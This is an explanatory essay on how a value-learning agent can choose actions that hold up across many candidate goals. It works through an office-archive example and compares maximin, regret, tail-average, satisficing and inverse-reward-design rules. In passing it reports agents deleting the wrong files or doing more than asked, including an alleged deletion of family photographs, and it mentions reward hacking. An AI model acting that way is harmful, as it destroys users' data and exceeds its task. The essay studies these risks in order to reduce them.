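# Choosing actions that are robust across many candidate goals during value learning

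## Acting before the goal is known

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or instructions, instead of pursuing a goal that a designer fixed in advance. The system usually represents what it infers as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The best-known technique, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high total under a given reward function. Several reward functions normally fit the evidence, and each is a candidate goal.

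A system that is learning human goals may have to act before the evidence singles out one candidate. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses the most demanding form of value learning, in which a system learns human goals well enough to pursue them better than people can. It lists using a learned function "before it has converged" among the practical problems that disappear only with unlimited data and computing power. Real systems have limited amounts of both, so they need some rule for choosing an action that does acceptably under many candidate goals. Climate and water planners have worked on a similar problem for decades, since they must choose plans without agreed probabilities for future conditions.

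### Why the evidence leaves several goals open

Suppose an office's shared archive is nearly full. For some weeks an AI agent has watched the office manager delete duplicate videos and abandoned downloads, and now she asks it to clear out the rest of the old material. She may want as much free space as possible, she may want space but expect recent records to survive, or she may care mostly that nothing irreplaceable disappears. Her deletions fit all three goals, because the files she deleted took up space, were not records and were easy to replace.

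Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probability of taking each action, in every state. An optimal policy for a reward function earns at least as much expected total reward as any other policy, usually with later rewards discounted.

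Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from a policy or from samples of it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the problem as inherently ill-posed, since one policy can be optimal for many reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four states in which an expert keeps heading back to state s1. From s1, the expert's next action leads to s1 again with probability 0.4, and to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value s1 itself, but could just as well value s2 or s3 and go to s1 only to reach it.

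Candidate goals can also agree everywhere the system has been and disagree somewhere new. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot whose designer wrote a reward function with grass and dirt paths in mind. A reward function that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour everywhere she tested the robot, because none of those places contained lava.

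Human error adds a further ambiguity. If the manager deletes the only copy of a signed lease, she may have wanted it gone or she may have misread the file name. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues explain that many pairs of a reward function and a planner (the process that turns a goal into behaviour) can account for the same actions. They cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring simple explanations does not, in general, identify the true pair. The essay *Future directions for ambitious value learning* notes that behaviour alone cannot even distinguish a fully rational person from a fully anti-rational one. Most methods resolve this ambiguity by assuming a particular model of how people err, which is risky. Schwarzer and colleagues report that, where actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in that model can lead to an almost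 arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

More evidence about the goal helps, when it is available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of feedback as a constraint. If a person judges one course of events no better than another, this rules out every reward function that scores the first one higher. The reward functions that satisfy all the constraints form the "feasible set", which new feedback can shrink but never enlarge. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and plan as if it were the true goal, without estimating the loss if it is not.

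### The archive in numbers

The table below lists three courses of action for the agent and three candidate goals, with a probability for each goal. "Bold" deletes every large file that nobody has opened lately. "Hedge" deletes only duplicates and files that somebody could probably recreate, and "wait" leaves the archive alone. Each stands for a whole policy, since clearing an archive takes many deletions. The figures are illustrative.

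| Action | G1: free the most space (0.6) | G2: free space but keep recent records (0.3) | G3: keep whatever is irreplaceable (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bold" | 10 | 6 | −10 |
| "hedge" | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| "wait" | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The probabilities in the top row are the agent's reward posterior, meaning the probabilities it gives the candidate goals after seeing the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir compute a posterior with Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability that a person with that goal would have acted as observed. For the second factor they assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

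P(R | O) ∝ exp(α · Σ Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R)) · P(R)

Here R is a candidate reward function, P(R) its prior probability, and O the observed list of states sᵢ and actions aᵢ. Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ, R) is the total reward under R that a person can expect after taking action aᵢ in state sᵢ and acting optimally afterward. α measures confidence in the person's ability to choose well. When α = 0, the actions give no information about the goal. As α grows, an action that is poor under a given goal becomes stronger evidence against that goal.

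The formula also implies that an agent can learn very little from weeks of observation. If deleting duplicates is equally likely under G1, G2 and G3, Bayes' theorem multiplies all three priors by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. The probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would then come from what the agent assumed about office managers at the start. Only an action that is more likely under some goals than others could change them, such as keeping a large folder of old letters.

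Agents already receive requests as vague as the manager's. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting stale branches or expired files. For each task, they kept the environment and the correct action fixed and varied only how clearly the wording stated the action, how uniquely it identified the object, and how far it suggested a mistake would spread. Some versions said only "the old one" where several objects matched. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent touched the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Agents were barely less willing to act when the wording suggested that a mistake would reach shared or production systems. No human approved individual commands, so these figures would overstate the damage in an office where somebody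 checks each deletion.

An entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, resembles the archive case more closely. In February 2026 the investor Nick Davidov alleged that Anthropic's Claude Cowork deleted a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs when its task was to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. Apple's support staff later helped him recover the photographs. The agent may have understood the goal and run the wrong command, so the incident is better evidence of what is at stake under G3 than of a misread goal.

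### Why averaging over goals brings no caution

The obvious way to use a reward posterior is to average. The agent takes the value of an action under each goal, weights it by the probability of that goal, and adds up the results:

- "bold": 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × (−10) = 6.8
- "hedge": 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.8
- "wait": 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.0

"Bold" wins, although it is the only action with a terrible result under any of the goals.

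A second agent is certain of its goal. Its single reward function gives "bold" 6.8, "hedge" 5.8 and "wait" 2.0, so it also chooses "bold". Someone watching the two agents could not tell which one was uncertain.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that this holds in general. Write R for the list of rewards, one for each state. For any fixed policy π, the list of values that the policy earns from each starting state is

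V^π(R) = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix, T^π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and γ is the discount factor, a number below one that shrinks later rewards. The matrix in front of R depends on the policy and on the environment, but not on the rewards. The value is therefore a weighted sum of the rewards with fixed weights, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

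E[V^π(R)] = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ E[R]

The left side is the policy's average value over the posterior, and the right side is its value under the mean reward function, E[R]. A policy that maximises one side also maximises the other, so an agent that averages over its candidate goals behaves exactly like an agent certain of the mean reward function. Schwarzer and colleagues prove the same equivalence for infinite sets of states, provided total rewards are bounded. The mean need not match any candidate goal. In the archive example, it gives the three actions values of 6.8, 5.8 and 2.0, which no candidate does.

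The spread of an action's values across the goals therefore has no influence on the choice. The averaging agent is indifferent between "bold" and an action worth 6.8 under every goal, though "bold" may destroy the only copies of old letters and the other action risks nothing. G3 does affect the choice, because "bold" would lose to "hedge" if its value under G3 fell below −20, or if the probability of G3 rose above 17.5% while G1 stayed twice as likely as G2. In both cases the choice changes because the mean values change, and uncertainty about the goal has no effect when those means stay the same.

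*Future directions for ambitious value learning* argues against relying on uncertainty alone to make a value learner safe. Once the system had updated on all possible information, it would maximise a single function, the expectation over its remaining uncertainty, and all the dangers of maximising a slightly wrong function would return. The essay adds that most researchers do not regard uncertainty as a solution to those dangers, though they may find it useful for other reasons.

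One such reason is that an uncertain agent may expect to learn more, which the equivalence leaves out. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses an agent that acts under uncertainty until a correction reveals the true reward function. Its best policy balances the reward it can earn before the correction against its ability to pursue whichever goal turns out to be true afterwards. The agent therefore has a reason not to delete things it may later learn to value. As the expected wait for the correction grows without limit, that reason fades, and the agent can do no better than maximise the average reward. Caution must then come from the prospect of learning or from a decision rule that does not average rewards across the candidate goals.

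### Deep uncertainty

Averaging also requires probabilities that the people affected can accept. Suppose the records office, which shares the archive, assigns probabilities of 0.4 to G1, 0.2 to G2 and 0.4 to G3. Then "bold" averages 1.2, "hedge" 4.2 and "wait" 2.0, so the recommendation changes to "hedge". If the manager's past deletions are equally likely under all three goals, they are no evidence of whose probabilities are right.

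Planners call this condition deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, says it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the models that describe a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. In the traditional response, which RAND calls "predict-then-act", planners settle on a forecast and look for the best plan for it. In the alternative, they look for a plan that performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is not the best plan for any single one. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says that robust decision making, which stress-tests plans over very many futures, aims to produce better decisions rather than better predictions.

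The planner's problem has the same form as the agent's. A water agency comparing reservoir designs can make a table with a row for each design and a column for each possible climate, then fill in how well each design would perform. An agent can make the same kind of table with actions as rows and candidate goals as columns. Any rule that picks a row using only the numbers will work on either table, which is why planning methods are worth considering for value learning. The overlap is more than an analogy because RAND's definition already includes disagreement about the value of outcomes. Some reward-learning researchers have also stopped relying on probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli guard against the worst reward function in the feasible set because, they say, they know only that the true goal is in the set and have no distribution over its members.

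The correspondence fails in two places. First, planners usually score every future on one agreed scale, but each candidate goal has its own. A water shortage of a million cubic metres is the same quantity in a wet century as in a dry one. The 10 under G1, however, measures disk space, while the −10 under G3 measures the loss of originals, and the manager's past deletions don't show how many gigabytes an original is worth to her. Any figure that combines columns, including the 6.8 for "bold", therefore depends on a choice of common units.

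The other difference favours the archive agent, which can ask the manager whether any of the old files are the only copies. A water agency can build in stages and wait for longer rainfall records, but it gets that evidence only as the years pass. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes the option of consulting a person in a formal game between a person and a robot that is unsure of the person's preferences. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The manager may misunderstand the agent's question or answer it carelessly, and the agent must interpret her reply as it does the rest of her behaviour, but she can reply before the agent has deleted anything.

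## The decision rules and what each would choose

Unlike averaging, several decision rules depend on how widely an action's results vary across the candidate goals, and they lead to different choices about the archive. The table below shows their scores for the three actions. Higher is better, except for regret.

| Rule | Score | "bold" | "hedge" | "wait" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | average over the reward posterior | 6.8 | 5.8 | 2.0 | "bold" |
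| Maximin | worst value under any goal | −10 | 1 | 2 | "wait" |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | halfway between worst and best value | 0 | 4 | 2 | "hedge" |
| Minimax regret | largest regret under any goal | 12 | 3 | 8 | "hedge" |
| Tail average, worst 10% | average over the worst tenth of the posterior | −10 | 1 | 2 | "wait" |
| Tail average, worst 40% | average over the worst two fifths | 2 | 4 | 2 | "hedge" |
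| Satisficing, threshold 1 | number of goals under which the value is at least 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | "hedge" or "wait" |
| Satisficing, threshold 5 | number of goals under which the value is at least 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | "bold" or "hedge" |

In the formulas below, Vᵢ(a) is the value of action a under candidate goal Gᵢ, and pᵢ is the probability of that goal. Expected value is Σᵢ pᵢVᵢ(a). It uses every number in the archive table, but only through this weighted sum.

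### Maximin, Hurwicz and minimax regret

Maximin chooses the action whose worst result over the candidate goals is best:

maxₐ minᵢ Vᵢ(a)

Maximin chooses "wait", whose lowest value is 2, over "hedge", whose lowest value is 1. The rule uses only the lowest value in each row and doesn't use the probabilities. It would still choose "wait" if "hedge" were worth 700 under G1 instead of 7, or if G3 had a probability of one in a million, as long as G3 stayed in the table.

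Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and decision in climate change economics*, observe that maximin needs less information than the other rules they review because it requires only a ranking of outcomes. With candidate goals, the ranking has to compare values under different goals, so it depends on the zero point of each goal's value scale. Heal and Millner also describe how Woodward and Bishop used maximin to compare climate policies under a catastrophic scenario and a milder one, allowing a change of course in 2085. Under maximin, the best choice was to plan for the catastrophe and relax the policy later if the milder scenario proved correct.

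The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a mixture of an action's worst and best results:

α · minᵢ Vᵢ(a) + (1 − α) · maxᵢ Vᵢ(a)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst result, though some authors use it for the weight on the best. "Bold" scores 10 − 20α, "hedge" scores 7 − 6α, and "wait" always scores 2. The rule chooses "bold" if α is below about 0.21, "hedge" if α is between about 0.21 and 0.83, and "wait" if α is above about 0.83.

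Hurwicz's rule also ignores probabilities and every result between the two extremes. "Bold" could be worth −9 under G2 instead of 6 and its score would be the same. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) make this objection to a version of the rule that mixes the lowest and highest expected values over a set of probability distributions. They imagine two tax policies that do equally well if markets work as textbooks assume and equally badly if markets fail severely, but only one does well under moderate market failure. That policy seems more robust, but the rule can rank the other one higher for doing even slightly better at an extreme.

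Minimax regret starts from what an action gives up. For one goal, an action's regret is the value lost compared with the best action for that goal:

regretᵢ(a) = maxₐ′ Vᵢ(a′) − Vᵢ(a)

The best values in the archive table are 10 under G1, 6 under G2 and 2 under G3. "Bold" therefore has regrets of 0, 0 and 12, "hedge" has 3, 1 and 1, and "wait" has 8, 4 and 0. Minimax regret chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest, which is "hedge". Unlike maximin, it takes into account the 8 that "wait" gives up under G1. It doesn't require probabilities, but the differences between values must be meaningful, not just their ranking. Because regret is measured against the best available action, adding an action to the table can change the choice between the others.

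In one climate application, the columns differ in values as well as in facts. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, combined six climate models with seven discount rates from 1% to 7%. The discount rate sets how much less later costs count, so choosing it is partly an ethical decision about later generations. They objected to settling on a single rate, whether by averaging or otherwise. They compared 43 policies: the best emissions path for each of the 42 pairs of model and rate, and doing nothing. Minimax regret led to a discount rate of 2%. For most of the weights on costs and damages they tried, the minimax-regret policy kept warming below 2°C above the level of 1900–10.

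### The tail average

The tail average scores an action by its average result over the worst stated share of the reward posterior. Finance researchers call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a share q, the formula is

T_q(a) = (1/q) · Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(a)

To find the weights wᵢ, one starts with the goal under which the action does worst, takes as much of that goal's probability as fits into q, and moves to the next-worst goal until the weights add up to q. The worst 40% for "bold" consists of the 0.1 on G3 and the 0.3 on G2:

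- "bold": (0.1 × (−10) + 0.3 × 6) / 0.4 = 2
- "hedge": (0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.4 = 4
- "wait": (0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.4 = 2

At q = 100%, all three actions have the same values as under expected value, so the agent chooses "bold". At 10%, only G3 counts and the agent chooses "wait", as under maximin. The agent switches from "wait" to "hedge" when q passes about 13%, and from "hedge" to "bold" at about 67%.

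Unlike maximin, the tail average gives little weight to a very improbable goal unless q is also very small. It still ignores good results outside the tail. At 40%, "bold" would score 2 even if it were worth 1,000 under G1. The rule also needs a posterior, and its results can be very sensitive to the probability of an unlikely goal. The records office gives G3 a probability of 0.4, so G3 makes up all of its worst 40%, and the choice at 40% changes from "hedge" to "wait".

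### Satisficing

A satisficing rule sets a threshold τ for what counts as good enough, then counts the candidate goals under which an action reaches it:

S_τ(a) = the number of goals with Vᵢ(a) ≥ τ

At a threshold of 1, "hedge" and "wait" pass under all three goals. At 2, only "wait" does. At 5, "bold" and "hedge" each pass under two goals and "wait" passes under none. At 6, only "bold" passes under two. A small change in the threshold can therefore produce any of the three choices.

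The count does not measure how badly an action fails. At a threshold of 5, "bold" misses by 15 under G3 and "hedge" by only 4, but the two actions tie. Weighting each goal by its probability does not separate them, since both pass with a total probability of 0.9. The agent needs another way to break ties.

Users of robust decision making often apply the threshold to regret instead and look for a plan with small regret across many futures. If the agent tolerates a regret of up to 3, "hedge" passes under all three goals, "bold" under two and "wait" under one.

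### Savage's case for averaging

Many economists and philosophers hold that a rational agent must maximise expected value, however little it knows. They rely mainly on a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage considered preferences between "acts", each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution. Utility here is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. As Heal and Millner explain, the distribution is derived from the person's own preferences, so the theorem applies even to someone with no information.

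The most contested axiom is the sure-thing principle, which says that a choice between two acts should not depend on states in which both have the same result. Maximin violates it. Suppose plan A is worth 10 under G1 and 0 under G2, while plan B is worth 3 under both. If each plan is worth −10 under G3, maximin rates them equally. If each is worth 5 under G3, maximin prefers plan B, although the plans' values under G1 and G2 have not changed.

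The sure-thing principle also affects how an agent carries out a plan. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, explains that the principle, together with Savage's method of updating on evidence, is equivalent to two properties combined. An agent with "dynamic consistency" remains willing to follow the plan it judged best at the start. An agent with "consequentialism" considers only what can still happen, and ignores resources already spent and possibilities already ruled out. An agent that averages and updates with Bayes' theorem has both properties, which makes its long plans much easier to compute and to trust.

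But consistent preferences can rest on arbitrary probabilities. Savage's axioms don't favour the agent's original probabilities over the records office's. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) argues that an agent without enough information to form a prior is more rational if it admits this than if it pretends to have one.

Defenders of averaging can reply that a decision has to be based on something. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, accepts that the evidence does not settle the probabilities of climate outcomes, but he advises keeping expected value and doing "your best with probabilities and values". This is reasonable when all the plausible probabilities lead to the same choice. In the archive they lead to different choices, which illustrates Mogensen and Thorstad's worry about optimising for a single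 best guess. Savage recommended his theory only for "small worlds", in which one can work through the possibilities before choosing.

### Ambiguity and sets of probabilities

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms when their information is poor. His best-known example is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

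No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies the opposite. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the bets on two colours only add the same prize for yellow to the bets on one. When Ellsberg tried such bets on leading theorists, some, including Savage, kept their choices even after seeing the conflict with the axioms.

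Maximin can't account for these preferences, because every bet has a worst result of nothing, and Hurwicz's rule fails too, because every bet also has a best result of $100. In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler published a rule that can. It replaces the single probability distribution with a set C of distributions, and scores an act f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

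In the urn, every distribution in C gives red a probability of 1/3, while black may have any probability from 0 to 2/3. Red therefore beats black on worst-case probability by 1/3 to 0, and "black or yellow" beats "red or yellow" by 2/3 to 1/3.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, as Savage had done for averaging. They kept most of the usual requirements but weakened one about mixtures, so that mixing each of two acts with the same third act has to preserve the preference between them only if the third act has the same result in every state. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a person who is indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

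For the archive, let C contain the agent's original probabilities, the records office's, and every mixture of the two. The lowest expected values are 1.2 for "bold", 4.2 for "hedge" and 2.0 for "wait", so the rule chooses "hedge". The rule reduces to expected value if C contains only the agent's original probabilities, to maximin if C contains every distribution, and to the tail average if C contains every distribution that gives no goal i a probability above pᵢ/q.

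One criticism of this rule is that a single pessimistic distribution decides the score, however implausible it may be compared with the rest of C. The "smooth ambiguity" model, which Heal and Millner describe, instead gives each distribution a weight. It calculates an action's expected value under each distribution, applies a function that grows more slowly at higher values, and takes the weighted average of the results. Suppose the agent gives its original probabilities a weight of 0.8 and the records office's a weight of 0.2. A weighted average of the expected values favours "bold" over "hedge", by 5.68 to 5.48. If the agent takes the square root of each expected value before averaging, "hedge" wins by 2.34 to 2.31. The agent must choose the weights and the function, which are as open to dispute as the original probabilities.

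Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, raise a more serious objection. They argue that the choices in Ellsberg's examples look sensible only because each person makes a single decision. Suppose a person will win if the ball is yellow. If it is not yellow, she will learn this and then bet on red or black. In advance, planning to bet on black gives her a known 2/3 chance of winning, while planning to bet on red might give her only 1/3, so she plans to bet on black. Once she learns that the ball is not yellow, she updates every distribution in C. The probability of red then lies between 1/3 and 1 and that of black between 0 and 2/3, so under the same rule she now bets on red.

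If she foresees this reversal, she will prefer to choose her colour before learning anything, and so will turn down free information. If she instead forces herself to follow the original plan, her later choices can depend on irrelevant sunk costs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most people would find such behaviour absurd once they saw it, and would then reconsider the choices that led to it. They suggest people distrust unknown odds because, in ordinary life, an opponent may have rigged them. In an experiment where nobody can rig the odds, that habit is a mistake. They explicitly leave minimax regret out of their critique.

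Siniscalchi replies that the person values commitment and is not averse to information itself, since the news about yellow does her no harm if she can commit in advance to betting on black. In his view, a theorist can have any two of three things: full freedom to represent attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism, and dynamic consistency. Giving up one is a trade-off, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein's embarrassment reflects their preference about which to keep. He agrees with them that it is irrational to ignore the possible reversal and so sometimes choose an option that is worse in every state.

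Siniscalchi's reply shows that a careful agent can use such a rule without contradicting itself. The practical difficulty remains for value learning, where the free information may be the office manager's answer to a question. A designer would want the agent to ask her, and might also want it to be able to change its plan after hearing the answer.

### Robust satisficing as a norm

*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes "robust satisficing" as the standard of rational choice when probabilities are unreliable. The decision-maker decides what outcome would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances.

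Mogensen and Thorstad examine the case for this norm as planners use it in robust decision making. Its developers cite the "domain criterion", which M. K. Starr proposed in 1966, as an inspiration. Starr's rule considers every possible assignment of probabilities to the states, weights them equally, and chooses the action with the highest expected value under the largest share of them. In the archive, the rule chooses "hedge", which is best for about 68% of the assignments, against 28% for "bold" and 4% for "wait". A satisficing version counts the assignments under which an action's expected value reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 5, "hedge" passes for about 33%, "bold" for 30% and "wait" for none.

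Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this procedure brings back the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. Giving every assignment equal weight looks like having a probability distribution over probability distributions. Averaging over it would give each of the three goals a probability of 1/3, and the agent could then maximise expected value as usual. Savage had already made this argument against second-order probabilities.

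They answer that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the assignments is correct. Someone with very poor evidence may have no correct assignment to discover, and then the weights measure only how much of the set supports an action. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how persuasive this is. They note that planners often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. They also find the objection harder to avoid when the rule counts possible futures directly, since exactly one future will happen.

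A second difficulty is explaining why an agent should settle for an option that is merely good enough. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of satisficing, described people who save effort by examining options one at a time and stopping at the first acceptable one. That reason does not apply to an agent that already has the whole table.

Mogensen and Thorstad find a different reason in voting theory. Starr's rule resembles an election in which each probability assignment votes for its favourite act. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combination of taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer taxes alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the combination, its supporters may split 30% to 30%, and taxes alone will win. Under approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one version would also vote for the other. Satisficing with a threshold fixed in advance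 protects against vote splitting in the same way, but satisficing with a threshold on regret does not.

They also prefer a fixed threshold because a catastrophe is bad whatever the alternatives were. If a failing disk meant that every action would destroy the only copies of the old letters, each action might have little regret under G3, but none would be good enough. They respond to the worry that satisficing permits needlessly poor choices by saying that passing the threshold could be only a necessary condition for choosing an action. At a threshold of 1, for example, the archive agent could reject "bold" and then use expected value to choose "hedge" over "wait".

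The voting argument supports satisficing over Starr's rule, but Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge that a voting method without a threshold might be better still. They also limit their defence to uncertainty about facts and set aside disagreement about values. Whether it extends to candidate goals depends partly on whether the manager has a definite goal for the agent to discover. If she does, counting goals is hard to distinguish from giving them equal probabilities. If she has not yet decided how much the old letters matter to her, there may be no single correct goal, and the reply about weights that are not probabilities becomes more plausible.

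## Planning against a sample of possible reward functions

The archive table has three candidate goals, but a reward posterior usually covers infinitely many. An agent can still use the same decision rules if it samples reward functions from the posterior and treats each as a column of the table. Researchers developed the best-known methods of this kind between 2017 and 2021, mostly for simulated robots in small environments.

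### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who gave the example of a robot meeting lava that its designer had not considered, proposed inverse reward design. They call the reward function the designer writes down the proxy reward, because it may differ from what she wants. Their agent treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward function, whereas an ordinary agent simply maximises it. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour she would value in the training environment, the setting she had in mind, but assumes nothing about the proxy's effects elsewhere.

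The reward functions are linear. Each path ξ through the environment has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and its total reward is wᵀφ(ξ), where w is a list of weights. If w\* stands for the true weights, w̃ for the proxy's weights and M̃ for the training environment, the probability that the designer writes a given proxy is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w\*ᵀφ̃)

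Here φ̃ is the average list of features that an agent would collect by following the proxy in the training environment, and β measures confidence in the designer's skill. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

P(w\* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w)

Z̃(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. If the training environment has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for all of these proxies, so the lava weight in w drops out of both the exponential and Z̃(w). The proxy therefore gives no direct evidence about that weight, whatever value it assigns to lava.

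Computing Z̃(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. The other uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, as if the designer had given β demonstrations with the features φ̃.

The agent then draws a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and plans for the worst of them. It can look for one worst reward function for the whole path:

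max over ξ of minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

Or it can look for a new worst reward function at each state sₜ along the path:

max over ξ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(sₜ)

The second formula is more cautious. Suppose "hedge" has two steps. Deleting duplicates is worth 1, 3 and 3 under G1, G2 and G3, and deleting files that somebody could recreate is worth 6, 2 and −2. The totals are 7, 5 and 1, as in the archive table, so the whole-path formula scores "hedge" at 1. The step-by-step formula adds the worst value of each step, 1 and −2, for a score of −1, even though the plan's total is at least 1 under every candidate goal.

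Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step formula substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. They suspect this is because the whole-path formula requires a single sampled reward function to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, while the step-by-step formula only requires the sample to include one pessimistic function for each kind. The results also depended on which outcome they set to zero under every sampled function.

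The sample size also implicitly sets how cautious the worst-case rule is. In the archive example, the rule chooses "wait" if the sample includes G3 and otherwise chooses "bold", whose lowest value under the other two goals is 6. G3 has a probability of 0.1, so ten draws from the posterior include it about 65% of the time, and 44 draws about 99% of the time. With a small sample, the choice therefore depends partly on chance.

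### The Lavaland test

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a set of simulated grids in which a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava and compared it with the share for a robot that followed the proxy literally.

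In two simple versions, the robot had an indicator for each kind of terrain. The first version tested for side effects of a proxy whose designer had never considered lava. The second tested for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy while doing badly on the true goal. The robot had two sensors that agreed on the training maps, but on the test maps one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that took the proxy literally might head for the lava. The cautious robot preferred a target that both sensors registered as one, because a reward function that relied on either sensor would explain the designer's proxy equally well. In both versions, inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava.

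In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator and received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The results were close to those of the simple versions when the researchers fitted the proxy directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and targets. All the methods did worse when the researchers first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and then assigned rewards to the labels.

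The classifier caused two problems. First, it had no label for lava, so it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target, which attracted the literal robot. Second, inverse reward design had to fit a reward function that was linear in the raw numbers to behaviour that depended on the labels, and also estimate how uncertain that fit was. Finding a reasonable fit was much easier without the classifier. This matters outside Lavaland because many real systems sort their inputs into categories before evaluating them.

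Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as "a giant pot of gold". If the training maps contain no gold, the proxy provides no more evidence about gold than about lava. Some sampled reward functions will then penalise gold, and the robot avoids it because it plans for the worst case. The method also fails if no reward function in the prior is close to the true one. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of the three would probably not express what the designer wants.

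*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended the method so that a person answers questions about batches of new environments while the robot plans cautiously. Liampas tried two planning rules. One uses the step-by-step worst case, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance (how widely the rewards spread around their average) from each state's average reward.

A variance penalty has a serious flaw, because it can make the agent reject an action for having improved. This happens in the archive if the agent applies the penalty to whole plans. With a multiple of 1, "hedge" scores 5.8 − 3.36 = 2.44 and beats "wait", which scores 2. If the value of "hedge" under G1 rises from 7 to 10 and stays the same under the other goals, its average rises to 7.6, but its variance rises to 9.84. Its score then falls to −2.24, and the agent chooses "wait". The tail average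 avoids this problem because improving an action under one goal never lowers its score.

### BROIL: mixing the average and the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, wanted to avoid both the recklessness of averaging and the timidity of worst-case planning. They argue that the right amount of caution depends on the task. A self-driving car should treat an unknown object in the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner can afford to cross an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. Their method, BROIL, maximises a mixture of the average over the posterior and the tail average:

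λ · Σᵢ pᵢVᵢ(a) + (1 − λ) · T_q(a)

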